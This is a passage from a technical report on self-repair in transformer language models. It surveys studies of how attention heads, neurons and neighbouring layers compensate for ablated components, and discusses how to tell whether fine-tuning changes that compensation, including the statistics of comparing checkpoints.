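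These are models of different sizes, not two checkpoints of one model, and the number of ablated heads also differed. Fine-tuning usually changes a model much less than a thirtyfold increase in parameters does. Still, the result is an observed example of the invented case, with equal direct effects and unequal damage in means taken over many prompts.

### Judging a difference between checkpoints

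Because repair varies this much, a modest difference in average damage between two checkpoints may be sampling noise. Suppose the damage from ablating a head has a standard deviation of 1.0 logit across prompts in each checkpoint, and the averages differ by 0.15 logits. If a researcher tests each checkpoint on its own set of 200 prompts, the standard error of the difference is √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.10 logits, so the gap is only 1.5 standard errors.

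Using the same 200 prompts for both checkpoints makes the comparison more precise because much of the variation in damage comes from the prompts. If the two checkpoints' damages have a correlation of 0.8 across prompts, the difference on each prompt has a standard deviation of √(1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8) = 0.63. The standard error falls to 0.045, and the same gap of 0.15 is more than three standard errors from zero. The researcher has to subtract prompt by prompt before computing the error, because separate error bars for the two checkpoints ignore the correlation.

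Resampling adds noise, as McGrath and colleagues found. If the choice of replacement adds another 1.0 logit of standard deviation to the difference on each prompt, the standard error is 0.084 with one replacement per prompt and 0.048 with an average over 15. Using the same source prompts for both checkpoints also helps, because an unusual prompt then affects both.

In general text, neighbouring tokens share a context, so 1,000 tokens from one article carry less information than 1,000 tokens from separate articles. The uncertainty should therefore be computed across documents.

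Searching for changed heads can also produce false positives. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so testing each at the 5% level would flag about seven by chance even if fine-tuning had changed none. Choosing the heads on one set of prompts and measuring them on another avoids this. Within each model, Gupta and colleagues selected heads and set the ablation strength on 1,000 prompts, and kept another 2,000 for evaluation.

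Average damage can also stay the same when self-repair changes. For example, suppose a head has a direct effect of 1.0 on every prompt. In the base model, later components make up exactly 1.0 each time, so ablation does no damage. In the tuned model, they make up nothing on half the prompts and 2.0 on the other half. The average damage is zero in both checkpoints, but in the tuned model ablation lowers the logit by 1.0 on half the prompts and raises it by 1.0 on the rest. Plotting damage against direct effect for every prompt, as Rushing and Nanda did for single models, would reveal the difference.

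### Other kinds of damage

A model can compensate for a component that is only partly damaged. Gupta and colleagues also stored the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M at low precision, using a deliberately poor method so that the heads still worked, but badly. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, while the logit difference fell by only 0.54. Fine-tuning could weaken a head in a similar way, and the rest of the model might partly compensate without any ablation.

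Evidence from models that make predictions from tables is harder to interpret. *Is One Layer Enough?* (Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026) studied six such models and found substantial redundancy across layers in several of them. Redundancy can produce the same small drop in performance as self-repair, because removing a layer that adds nothing to the answer does no damage and leaves nothing to repair. To establish self-repair, an experiment must show that a layer has a large direct effect and that removing it does little damage, but measuring performance after removal shows only the damage.

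Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, deleted, replaced or misspelled parts of prompts and found that language models often still gave the right answer. They describe this as related to, but distinct from, compensation after internal ablation. Damaging a prompt changes the text but leaves every component working, so there is no removed direct effect to measure the recovery against.

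Garg and Beck trained a small attention-only model on clean number sequences and then fine-tuned it on moderately corrupted ones. Fine-tuning raised the share of the input that could be corrupted before accuracy fell to 50% from 40% to 90%, with no measurable loss of accuracy on clean sequences. Fine-tuning can therefore greatly change how robust a model is to damage while its ordinary performance stays the same, at least when the damage is to the input.

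## Experiments on which components compensate, and how

Compensation for an ablated component must come from something downstream of it. Rushing and Nanda divide the repair of an ablated head into the changes in direct effect of every later head and every later MLP layer, plus a remainder that they attribute to the final normalisation. The remainder was substantial, although they had expected the heads and MLP layers to account for nearly all of the repair.

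### The final normalisation

The normalisation divides the residual stream by a scale proportional to the stream's length. Call this scale s in the intact run and s′ after the ablation. The simplest case is the kind of last-layer head discussed earlier, where only the normalisation can respond. If the clean logit difference is L and the replacement adds nothing to the answer, Rushing and Nanda's formula for the change in logits rearranges to

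R = (s/s′ − 1)(L − D)

and dividing by the direct effect gives

r = (s/s′ − 1)(L/D − 1)

Suppose L is 10 logits and s/s′ is 1.02. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 logits, the change in scale restores 0.02 × 9.5 = 0.19 logits, or 38% of that effect. If the direct effect is 5 logits, it restores 0.1 logits, or 2%. A small change in scale can therefore hide a much larger share of a head's contribution when its direct effect is small.

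If s/s′ went above about 1.053, ablating the minor head would raise the logit difference. Rushing and Nanda observed such reversals when they zero-ablated a last-layer head in Pythia-160M. The correct token's logit sometimes rose even though the head had contributed positively to it.

The scale tends to shrink because when a head strongly predicts the right token, other components probably do too, so the head's output points partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream. Removing that output shortens the stream, and an unrelated replacement doesn't restore the length. Rushing and Nanda checked this on another head in the same model, using the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The scale shrank on 91% of these tokens under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation.

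Across models, and in many layers, this rescaling equaled about 30% of a head's direct effect. The figure is rough because it depends on the token selection and clipping described earlier. Rushing and Nanda caution that it may partly reflect how often the rescaling alone exceeded the direct effect, which happened on many tokens.

Ahmad and colleagues later found a much smaller role for normalisation in their true-or-false task. They examined one strongly compensating neuron in each of three models and calculated that rescaling could account for at most 4.5% of the change in the neuron's contribution. In half of the cases they checked, rescaling would have moved the contribution in the opposite direction from the observed change. Many units also switched from contributing against the correct answer to contributing for it, which rescaling cannot cause because it multiplies by a positive number.

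The 30% and 4.5% estimates are compatible because the first is a share of an ablated head's direct effect and the second is a share of the change in one downstream neuron. Ahmad and colleagues also used a different intervention. They gave the important neurons their values from a statement with the opposite answer, or pushed them further in that direction, which can lengthen the residual stream vector. In Qwen, the strongest version lengthened it enough on true statements that every surviving write counted 11% less after normalisation. They state that their audit does not carry over to deletion, so it gives no reason to ignore normalisation when two checkpoints are compared by ordinary ablation.

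Fine-tuning can change this kind of repair without changing the head or anything that reads from it. In the earlier example, other components changed the L/D term by raising the clean logit difference. Fine-tuning can also change the ratio s/s′. If other components start writing more in directions unrelated to the answer, the stream gets longer, ablating the head shortens it by a smaller proportion, and the repair fraction falls. Researchers can record both scales in each checkpoint and, for last-layer heads like the one above, calculate this part of the repair directly.

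### Neurons that stop erasing

McGrath and colleagues found that whole MLP layers opposed a component's signal less after that component was ablated. Rushing and Nanda call this reduced opposition anti-erasure. When the ablated component is an attention head, anti-erasure requires the later unit to depend on that head. If an earlier component drives both the head and the later unit, ablating the head leaves the opposition in place.

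To find the neurons involved, Rushing and Nanda ablated head 10.11 of Pythia-160M, which comes just before the last MLP layer. They kept the 2% of tokens on which that layer compensated most and picked the most responsive neuron for each. In most cases this neuron lowered the correct token's logit in the intact run and lowered it less after the ablation. The layer as a whole usually raised the logit even in the intact run, so measuring only the whole layer would not have revealed that these neurons lowered it.

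In tests on one late head in each of four models, a few neurons did much of the repair. On over 40% of the tokens tested in Llama-7B, where each layer has 11,008 neurons, the most responsive neuron compensated for at least 10% of the head's direct effect.

It is harder to say how much of the total repair these neurons explain. Rushing and Nanda gave no summary figure because small changes in the set-up could alter it considerably. They report informally that a few neurons often added up to nearly all of the layer's repair. Such sums can mislead because roughly 40% of the layer's neurons also changed a little, in both directions, so the largest positive changes can add up to more than the layer's net change. In Llama-7B, only the most responsive neuron typically opposed the right token in the intact run, so the other highly responsive neurons were doing something other than reducing their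 opposition to it.

Which neurons compensate also varies from prompt to prompt. After head 10.11 was ablated, no single neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens. Fine-tuning could make a neuron read the head's output more strongly, change what the neuron writes, or make it active on different prompts. A list of neurons chosen in the base model would therefore miss any that took over the role after tuning. It is safer to search each checkpoint separately on the same prompts, and to compare the net change in the whole layer as well.

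### Copy suppression

Some attention heads also oppose what earlier components predict. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one of them, head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, which Wang and colleagues had labelled a negative name mover. On general text, the head mainly lowers the logit of a word that the model is about to repeat.

After the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because the word has already appeared. Head 10.7 then attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

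McDougall and colleagues found both parts of this behaviour in the head's weights. For 85% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when they made the head attend only to that token, it was among the ten tokens the head suppressed most. For 96%, when they gave the head an input that predicted only that token, the head attended to it more than to any other. When they removed everything the head does except copy suppression, it kept 77% of its direct influence on the model's predictions.

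In the indirect-object task, the name movers predict "Mary", so head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers that name's logit. When the name movers are ablated, head 10.7 has less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues tested this by replacing the name-mover outputs that reach the two negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, with outputs from sentences about other people. In the intact model, both negative heads attend more to the right name than to the wrong one. After the replacement, this difference in attention was 0.08 for head 10.7 and practically zero for head 11.10.

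To divide up the repair, they recorded each later attention head's direct contribution to the logit difference before the ablation (x) and after it (y). The share explained by component c is

share of c = (y_c − x_c) / Σ (y_i − x_i)

where the sum runs over everything downstream of the name movers that they measured. The two negative heads together account for 39%.

This kind of share is hard to compare between checkpoints because it depends on every other component. Suppose ablation raises the negative heads' contribution by 0.39 logits in both checkpoints, while the other heads' combined contribution rises by 0.61 in the base model and 1.17 in the tuned one. The negative heads' share falls from 39% to 25% even though their contribution rises by the same amount, so the changes in logits are more informative than the shares.

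Much of the remaining 61% comes from backup heads, which raise the logit of whatever they attend to. When a name mover predicts a name, backup heads attend to that name less, while negative heads attend to it more and lower its logit. Ablating the name movers reverses both shifts in attention, so backup heads raise the correct name's logit more and negative heads lower it less.

Backup heads and negative heads may also respond to different parts of the name movers' output. One part points along the unembedding vector of the correct name and so raises its logit directly. When McDougall and colleagues removed the effect of this part from what the later heads use to direct their attention, most backup heads behaved much as before, so they must respond mainly to something else the name movers write. The negative heads depend on both signals.

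Fine-tuning could change copy suppression without changing the suppressing head. If earlier heads come to predict a name more strongly, head 10.7 may attend to that name more and suppress it more, even with the same weights. Ablating the earlier heads then removes more suppression, so self-repair increases because of a change upstream of head 10.7.

Fine-tuning could also change the suppressor itself. McDougall and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that such heads form to curb overconfidence, and removing head 10.7's direct effect changed GPT-2 small from overconfident to underconfident overall. Fine-tuning on a narrow task that the model nearly always gets right might therefore weaken the head, though this is speculation. The mechanism may also matter less in other models, since McDougall and colleagues found only weaker examples in the Pythia models.

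### Changing a signal by degrees

An ordinary ablation compares the model with and without a component, so it cannot show whether a later unit switches on once the damage passes some threshold or responds a little to every small change. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the strength of the intervention.

Experiments with the paired true and false statements described earlier identified a core of one or two neurons in each of four instruction-tuned models. Replacing the core's activations with those from the partner statement removed 53 to 57% of the margin between the right and wrong verdicts.

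Suppose a core neuron has activation a on one statement and a′ on its partner, with m halfway between them. The intervention sets the neuron to

a(λ) = m + (λ/2)(a − a′)

The intervention gets stronger as λ falls. At λ = 1 the neuron keeps its normal value. At λ = 0 its value is the midpoint, which is the same for both statements, and at λ = −1 it takes its value from the partner.

Ordinary ablations also set a value of λ, but the experimenter does not choose it. Suppose a neuron's activation in the base model is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Setting it to zero gives λ = −2, which doesn't just remove the signal but exaggerates the opposite one. If the activations in the tuned model are 3 and −1, setting the neuron to zero gives λ = −0.5. Zero ablation therefore moves the base model's signal twice as far from its starting point of λ = 1 as the tuned model's, so the damage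 could differ even if everything downstream were identical. Mean ablation has a milder version of this problem. It gives λ near 0 on average, but λ can be far from 0 for pairs whose two activations are close together.

### The affine law

At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much individual downstream units contributed to the verdict. They replaced a unit's activation with the value it takes on the partner statement, where they had shifted the core by the mirror-image amount, and recorded how much of the correct margin disappeared. Call this contribution E. It is positive if the unit supports the right verdict and negative if it opposes it. Between λ = 1 and λ = −1, they describe it with a straight line:

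E(λ) = own + γλ

The intercept, own, is what the unit contributes at the midpoint, when the core carries no information about the verdict. The slope γ measures how much of the core's signal reaches the verdict through the unit. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit a counterweight if γ is negative and a relay if it is positive.

For neuron 8773 in layer 31 of Mistral, for example, own is −0.39 and γ is −0.40. The neuron compensates purely by opposing less, lowering the margin by about 0.8 in the intact model, by 0.4 at the midpoint, and by roughly nothing once the core's signal is fully reversed.

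The researchers used only the weights to choose units, picking those that most strongly promote or suppress words such as "true", "wrong" or "fake". Of the 81 units that the core could influence, 68 met their criterion for following the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. The criterion was a slope reliably different from zero, which shows that a unit responds to the core but doesn't test whether the response is linear.

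The response is smooth and roughly linear, with some real curvature, but past λ = −1 it levels off and a straight line no longer fits. The researchers fitted each line at λ = 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at λ = ½ and −½. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance at the new doses, depending on the model, and typically missed by 9% of a unit's range. Joining neighbouring measurements with straight segments predicted the new points better than these lines did, and so did a fitted curve.

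Ahmad and colleagues also tried to predict the slopes without running the model. They compared the direction in which the core writes with the directions from which each unit reads, and scored the match against 2,000 random readers in the same layer. Better-matched units had larger slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. The score doesn't predict a slope's sign, and it predicts a unit's effect in the intact model about as well as it predicts the slope. Researchers could use it to choose which units to examine in a tuned checkpoint, but they would still need to measure the slopes.

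The effect of a single counterweight varied greatly between models. After a full reversal of the core, overriding one Gemma neuron removed 31% of the margin that was left on true statements, compared with 1.7% for the leading counterweight in Llama. Overriding Qwen's strongest counterweight made the margin larger, because at that dose the neuron was still opposing the right verdict, though far less than before. (These are shares of the remaining margin, so they are not repair fractions.)

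Not every unit responded to every kind of disturbance. Ahmad and colleagues also disrupted the verdict with a trained perturbation spread across all layers, and with that perturbation and the swap together. Of 31 units tested under all three conditions, 15 came to support the right verdict on both true and false statements in all three.

The earlier experiment on two name movers in GPT-2 small, which used 300 pairs of sentences, tests the law on a different task. Seven of the ten later heads followed the law, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, which was seven times as steep as the next. This fits its role as a copy suppressor.

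Two of the three exceptions, heads 10.1 and 10.6, are documented backups, but their slopes were too close to zero to distinguish from no response. Gong and colleagues saw the direct contribution of 10.6 triple after they removed the name movers, so the result for a head can depend on the intervention and the quantity measured. The third exception, head 11.10, had a curved response because it receives much of the name movers' influence through head 10.7. Controlling 10.7 as well made the curve nearly straight and almost quadrupled the slope.

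Ahmad and colleagues tested the four larger models on one task, reading the answer at a single token position, and leave open whether the law extends to generating longer text. The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays reflects how they chose the units, so it does not show how common either type is in a model. They report that the base versions of the four models respond the same way, which is relevant to what fine-tuning changes.

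### Recruited by damage or opposing all along

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that ablation recruits no components and only releases opposition that was already there. Earlier, Rushing and Nanda judged that self-repair was unlikely to have a single mechanism, and McDougall and colleagues found that, in the intact model, backup heads lack the large negative effects that copy suppressors have.

Part of the disagreement is about what "standing" compensation means. An ablation changes no weights, so any capacity to compensate must already exist, and in that sense all compensation is standing. The remaining factual questions are whether units respond gradually or only past a threshold, and whether they suppress the answer in the intact model.

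The evidence favours a gradual response. Besides the dose experiments, Rushing and Nanda found a head in GPT-2 medium that weakens in proportion to how much of its own output they add to its input.

The law does not answer the second question. A unit with own = −γ, such as one with an intercept of 0.5 and a slope of −0.5, contributes nothing in the intact model (λ = 1) and 0.5 at λ = 0. It obeys the law exactly and counts as a counterweight, but anyone who compared its contribution before and after an ablation would call it a dormant backup. This example is inferred from the equation, not observed in an experiment, though one of the fitted neurons comes close to it.

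| Unit | own | γ | E at λ = 1 | E at λ = 0 | E at λ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented unit that only opposes | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Invented unit that looks dormant | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Mistral, layer 31, neuron 8773 | −0.393 | −0.398 | −0.791 | −0.393 | 0.005 |
| Mistral, layer 24, neuron 4907 | 0.095 | −0.093 | 0.002 | 0.095 | 0.188 |

The contributions in the table come from the fitted lines. Neuron 4907 has almost no effect in the intact model but helps once the core's signal weakens. However, its intercept averages over true and false statements, so opposite effects on the two could be cancelling out.

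The toy model of erasure and self-repair from the previous section has the same form. If λ is the fraction of the component's signal u that remains, the later unit's response is b·u − (e + b)·u·λ, where e is the strength of erasure and b the strength of the backup. Erasure alone gives an intercept of zero, and a backup alone gives an intercept equal to −γ. Both cases follow the affine law, so finding that a unit follows it does not show whether the unit erases the signal or backs it up.

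Rushing and Nanda favour an explanation in which a component's output can be suppressed even if that component doesn't counteract any others. They suggest that when several heads can perform the same task, the first to perform it also writes a signal that the task is done, and later heads then reduce their output. To support this, they gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally read, and the backups began moving names. They acknowledge that the idea does not fit every kind of head.

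For the backup heads in GPT-2 small, Ahmad and colleagues' table lists only slopes. The negative slopes fit the earlier conclusion from Gong and colleagues' results that the name movers suppress the backups. They do not show that the backups oppose the right name in the intact model, which the intercepts would help to decide. "Standing" seems the right description of the coupling, but "opposing" fits the negative name movers and many of the neurons better than it fits the backups.

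Comparing two checkpoints therefore requires both the intercept and the slope. If fine-tuning shifts the intercept from 0.5 to 0 and leaves the slope at −0.5, the unit still compensates by 0.5 when the core moves from λ = 1 to λ = 0. But on ordinary prompts, the unit now takes 0.5 off the right answer, whereas before fine-tuning it contributed nothing.

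## Self-repair measured before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes self-repair, though few researchers have measured it in the same model before and after. Chhabra and colleagues tracked one attention head in GPT-2 small through fine-tuning on a single task. Ahmad and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of four larger models. Whether compensation grew or shrank in these experiments depends partly on whether one measures it in logits or as a share of what the model lost.

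### Self-repair of a name mover during tuning

Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on 6,360 sentences from the indirect-object task for 1 to 100 epochs. They measured the self-repair of head 9.9, one of the three name movers, by comparing its direct effect with how much the logit difference fell when they ablated it.

Self-repair rose roughly linearly with training time and then shifted abruptly. The paper does not explain the shift or state its direction, but it concludes that fine-tuning enhances self-repair. It suggests two causes, dropout during training and a growing number of backup name movers, and describes the investigation as initial.

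This self-repair is in logits, which makes the rise hard to interpret because the model's whole logit difference grew enormously during tuning.

| Epoch | Logit difference | Multiple of the base value | Share from components outside the original circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.55 | 1.0 | – |
| 1 | 6.32 | 1.8 | 19% |
| 3 | 11.56 | 3.3 | 19% |
| 10 | 15.51 | 4.4 | 10% |
| 25 | 19.47 | 5.5 | 2% |
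| 100 | 26.83 | 7.6 | 2% |

Between epochs 1 and 100, the logit difference more than quadrupled. Self-repair would also have more than quadrupled if the direct effect of head 9.9 had grown in proportion to the logit difference and the model had kept compensating for a constant share of that effect.

A constant share doesn't fit the reported curve very well, though. The logit difference grew by 2.6 logits per epoch between epochs 1 and 3, but by only 0.08 per epoch between epochs 50 and 100. If the direct effect of head 9.9 followed the same course, a constant share would make self-repair rise steeply and then flatten out. A straight rise over tens of epochs would mean that the share was changing, and the abrupt shift might mean the same. Dividing self-repair by the head's direct effect at each epoch would settle this. No new experiment is needed, because the formula that Chhabra and colleagues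 used already contains both quantities.

The growth in logits also affects Chhabra and colleagues' finding that ablating whole groups of heads did more damage after tuning. After 3 epochs the logit difference was 3.3 times its base value, so ablating a group whose importance relative to the rest of the model had not changed would do about 3.3 times as much damage. Only a larger increase would show that the group had become relatively more important. They also measured this damage in the circuits rather than the full models, so heads outside a circuit could not compensate.

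Tuning on one narrow task is an extreme case. Chhabra and colleagues also examined versions of GPT-2 tuned on broader data. The logit difference on the indirect-object task was 5.39 after tuning to follow instructions, 4.5 after tuning on mathematical text and 3.46 after tuning on Wikipedia articles. The largest of these is about 1.5 times the base model's value, so differences in scale alone would distort a comparison much less than they would after narrow tuning.

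### Heads that changed their role

Some of the growth after tuning comes from changes in the heads' attention patterns, not from multiplying the logits. After tuning, head 9.9 attended much less to the subject of the sentence, which scaling up its output would not cause. When Chhabra and colleagues copied attention patterns from the tuned model into the base model, the heads of the original circuit performed better there too.

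Chhabra and colleagues' second task comes closer to pure scaling. GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1715 to the year 17" with a later year. After 3 epochs of tuning on this task, the attention pattern of head 9.1 was very similar to the original, but its output in the direction of the starting year had grown from 17.31 to 36.72.

In the indirect-object task, head 10.10 changed role most clearly. In the base model it is a backup name mover with a direct contribution of 0.4 logits. After 3 epochs it contributed 1.8 logits, and it attended and copied much like an original name mover. Much of this increase comes from the general growth in logits, since a factor of 3.3 would alone raise the contribution from 0.4 to 1.3. The head's share of the logit difference rose only from 11% to 16%, so its new attention pattern is better evidence of a changed role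 than its larger contribution.

In an earlier version of the paper, Chhabra and colleagues add that after fine-tuning, the model compensates for the loss of head 10.10 as it does for the loss of the original name movers. Head 10.10 was a backup in the base model but had become a primary component with its own backups.

This is a problem when researchers identify the primary heads in the base model and ablate the same heads in the tuned one. If they ablate the original three name movers, head 10.10 still adds its 1.8 logits. That helps the tuned model keep giving the right answer, but it is not self-repair, because the head added the same amount before the ablation. Researchers who report only the remaining logit difference would mistake this contribution for compensation. The head may also have less left to add when the others are ablated. Self-repair could then fall after fine-tuning, even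 though more heads do the same job in the intact model.

The last column of the table is relevant to whether tuning creates more backups. Chhabra and colleagues searched for a new circuit at each stage and compared it with the original circuit running in the same tuned model. The new circuits grew larger, but from epoch 25 onwards the added components accounted for only about 2% of the logit difference. This doesn't rule out new backups, since a backup may contribute little until another component fails. Testing for them would require ablating the name movers at each epoch and counting the heads whose contribution rises.

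### Stronger name movers and stronger suppression

The negative name movers also grew stronger after fine-tuning, although they lower the logit of the correct name. Chhabra and colleagues found this counterintuitive. The increase is evidence against the speculation that fine-tuning on an easy task would weaken such heads.

One simple explanation is copy suppression. Copy suppression heads suppress whatever earlier heads predict, so stronger name movers give them more to suppress. Self-repair measured in logits can then increase without new backup heads or any effect of dropout.

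An experiment with deliberately wrong training data fits this explanation. Chhabra and colleagues tuned GPT-2 small on sentences that end with the subject's name, such as "Mark gave flowers to Mark". After 5 epochs, the logit difference had fallen from 3.55 to −11.06. Head 9.9 had switched to promoting the subject, and the negative name mover, head 11.10, had switched to suppressing it.

This surprised Chhabra and colleagues, because head 11.10 had already been lowering the logit of the indirect object, which would have helped on the new training data. But a copy suppressor would switch this way even if its weights were unchanged, because earlier heads now predict a different name. The experiment does not show whether head 11.10's weights also changed.

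When Chhabra and colleagues retrained the corrupted model on correct sentences, the heads returned to their original roles and performed them more strongly than in the base model. The heads recovered similarly after training on sentences that ended with a random name.

### Counterweights in base and instruction-tuned models

Ahmad and colleagues studied ordinary instruction tuning by repeating their true-or-false experiment on the base versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. In the base and instruction-tuned versions of each model, they shifted the signal of the same core neurons, which carry most of the verdict, and tracked the same downstream units.

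Ahmad and colleagues found that largely the same units compensated in the base and instruction-tuned checkpoints. In Gemma, 11 units pushed against the correct verdict when either checkpoint was intact, and all 11 pushed toward it in both once the core's signal had moved far enough. The same was true of six units in Mistral. In Qwen, the four neurons they examined most closely had the same order of strength in both checkpoints. The researchers conclude that this compensation comes from pretraining and persists through instruction tuning.

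But its strength did change. In the table below, the clean verdict is the gap between the right and wrong answers in the intact model, summed over a true statement and its false partner. The next column gives the contribution of one leading counterweight in each family after the strongest intervention, which shifted the core's signal four times as far as a full reversal.

| Model | Clean verdict, base / tuned | Unit's contribution, base / tuned | Contribution as a share of clean verdict, base / tuned | Share of lost margin restored, base / tuned |
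|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 2.0 / 8.4 | 0.09 / 0.28 | 4.5% / 3.3% | – |
| Gemma | 2.83 / 9.81 | 3.79 / 3.97 | 134% / 40% | 11–13% / 6–9% |
| Qwen | 6.16 / 18.87 | 7.15 / 8.74 | 116% / 46% | 22–27% / 9–10% |
| Mistral | 1.80 / 12.40 | 1.65 / 3.00 | 92% / 24% | 24–25% / 8–11% |

The last column gives the shares that Ahmad and colleagues calculated for the compensating units in three of the families. The shares of the clean verdict can be calculated from the two columns before them. They can exceed 100% because the strongest intervention removes more than the whole clean verdict and pushes the model towards the wrong answer.

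### Why logits and shares disagree

In all four families, the leading unit contributes more logits after tuning, but its share of the clean verdict is smaller because the verdict grew much faster than the contributions of the units that oppose it. In Gemma, the clean verdict grew by a factor of 3.5, while the leading unit's contribution rose by 5%, to 3.97 logits. If tuning had multiplied every logit by 3.5, that unit's contribution would have reached about 13 logits and its share would have stayed the same.

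Ahmad and colleagues write that instruction tuning amplifies the compensation in Qwen and Mistral in absolute terms. This is correct in logits, but the compensation became weaker relative to the signal that the units compensate for, and the relative change matters more when researchers compare ablation effects. If the repair fraction falls, damage grows by more than the direct effect does, so the difference in damage would exaggerate how much more the core contributes in the tuned model. This is the reverse of the example at the start of the report, where more compensation made an unchanged head look less important.

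The exact shares are somewhat uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, Ahmad and colleagues calculate that a single neuron in the tuned Gemma model restored 17% of the margin lost on true statements and 25% of the margin lost on false ones. Both figures are higher than the 6–9% for Gemma in the table, so the two calculations must differ in some way.

The single-neuron calculation also undercounts the neuron's response. It includes only the 0.47 logits that the neuron added on true statements after a full reversal of the core. Before the intervention, the neuron subtracted 1.42 logits, so its contribution changed by 1.89 logits, four times the amount counted. Self-repair is a change in contributions, so it should include the 1.42 logits that the neuron stopped subtracting.

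The checkpoints still differ when the whole change is counted. Under the strongest intervention, the contribution of Gemma's leading neuron changed by 4.81 logits in the base model (170% of the clean verdict) and 6.17 in the tuned one (63%). For Qwen's leading neuron, the changes were 12.06 (196%) and 14.50 (77%). The decline relative to the clean verdict seems fairly secure in these two families, even if its exact size is not.

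It is less clear that tuning changed the compensating neurons themselves. Their response levels off at large signals, so even with unchanged weights they might compensate for a smaller share of a much stronger core signal. Giving the tuned model a core signal of the same absolute size as in the base model could test this.

Tuning also changed how strongly some units oppose the correct verdict in the intact model. Gemma's leading neuron lowered the verdict by 1.02 logits in the base model and 2.20 in the tuned one. A second neuron in Qwen became less opposed, with its effect falling from 2.95 to 1.71 logits. In Llama, two units had only a weak effect in the intact base model but clearly opposed the verdict after tuning. They might have been mistaken for dormant backups in the base model, but they are plainly counterweights in the tuned one. These changes also affect the models' answers to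 ordinary prompts.

### How the choice of units and prompts affects the comparison

Ahmad and colleagues selected the core neurons and the downstream units in the tuned models, then looked for them in the base models. This favours units that are strong after tuning, so the comparison could easily miss a neuron that compensated in the base model but lost that role during tuning.

The selection could therefore make compensation seem to grow with tuning when it did not. It is less likely to explain the falling shares, since including the missing units would, if anything, raise the base models' totals. A separate search in each base model would probably leave the gap unchanged or widen it.

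The choice of core neurons could distort the results in either direction. If a base model spreads the verdict over additional neurons, shifting only the tuned model's core neurons in the base model leaves part of the signal intact. In the models with two core neurons, Ahmad and colleagues found that shifting both together at low doses moved the downstream units by more than the sum of the effects of shifting each alone. Overlooking a core neuron in the base model would therefore change both the damage and the response to it.

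Both checkpoints read the same prompts, without chat formatting, so differences between them must come from the weights. However, the tuned model may compensate for ablations differently in a conversation. Running it on both formats would separate the effect of the weights from that of the prompt.

### Neighbouring layers that cancel each other

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared whole layers on ordinary text, whereas experiments on individual heads and neurons start with a component that already looks important. For each token, they measured the cosine similarity between the vector that a layer adds to the residual stream and the vector that the next layer adds. The similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

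Averaged over about 100,000 tokens, the similarity between the outputs of neighbouring layers was about −0.2 in five of the seven model families studied: Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2. If the two output vectors are equally long, a similarity of −0.2 means that the next layer cancels a fifth of the previous layer's output. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average. The opposition between neighbouring layers was strongest in the first two-thirds of each model.

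To test whether the next layer responds to the previous one, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the previous layer's output. When they doubled it, the next layer opposed it more. When they removed it, the next layer's output often pointed in the direction of the removed output, especially in early layers. Between these two settings, the cosine similarity changed almost linearly. This resembles the gradual response of individual counterweights, but Patrawala and colleagues warn that removing a layer's output puts the model in an unusual state and may trigger other kinds of self-repair.

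They also examined which parts of a layer's output the next layer cancels. For a small change Δ in its input, the next layer's output changes by approximately JΔ, where J is a matrix. Along a direction in which J multiplies a vector by μ, the change that remains after the next layer is

Δ + μΔ = (1 + μ)Δ

At μ = −1 the next layer cancels the change completely, and at μ = 0 it leaves the change as it is. For the directions that carried most of the previous layer's output, the values of μ clustered around −1 and around 0.5. Removing the output along the first set of directions would make no difference one layer later, a repair fraction of 1. Removing it along the second set would produce a change 1.5 times the size of what was removed. Ablating a whole layer removes output along both sets, so fine-tuning could change the resulting damage by changing the proportions of the two. These values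 describe the residual stream and do not give a repair fraction for any particular answer.

### When this opposition develops

Patrawala and colleagues examined published checkpoints of OLMo 7B from different stages of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text. They found no consistent opposition between neighbouring layers after 5% of pretraining. Opposition was visible in the middle layers after 21%, and it later grew stronger and spread to more layers. It developed in the same way in two OLMo 2 models.

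Two checkpoints from the same pretraining run can therefore differ in how much their layers cancel each other's output. Even if a layer writes the same vector at both checkpoints, ablating it could do less damage at the later one because the next layer there already cancels part of that vector.

Patrawala and colleagues attribute the opposition to pretraining rather than post-training, which includes instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. The OLMo checkpoints support the claim that it originates in pretraining, but they don't show that post-training leaves its strength unchanged. Patrawala and colleagues also found the opposition in instruction-tuned models, but this doesn't establish that it is as strong there as in base models. Ahmad and colleagues' results show that individual counterweights can keep their role while their strength changes considerably.

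The amount of cancellation also depends on the text. In Llama 3.1 8B, Patrawala and colleagues counted how many pairs of neighbouring layers had a similarity below −0.1 at each token. Words such as "biodiversity" averaged fewer than 8 such pairs, while newlines and the words "user" and "assistant", which are common in chat formatting, averaged more than 11. The count also rose by about one for every 1,000 preceding tokens. If researchers give a base model plain text and its tuned version a longer, chat-formatted prompt, the amount of compensation could differ because of the prompt alone.

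GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models showed no such opposition between neighbouring layers. GPT-2 small still has backup heads and negative name movers, so heads can compensate for one another without this broader pattern. Results from GPT-2 small may be a poor guide to how fine-tuning changes compensation in Llama, Gemma, Qwen or Mistral, where many more layers may respond to an ablation.

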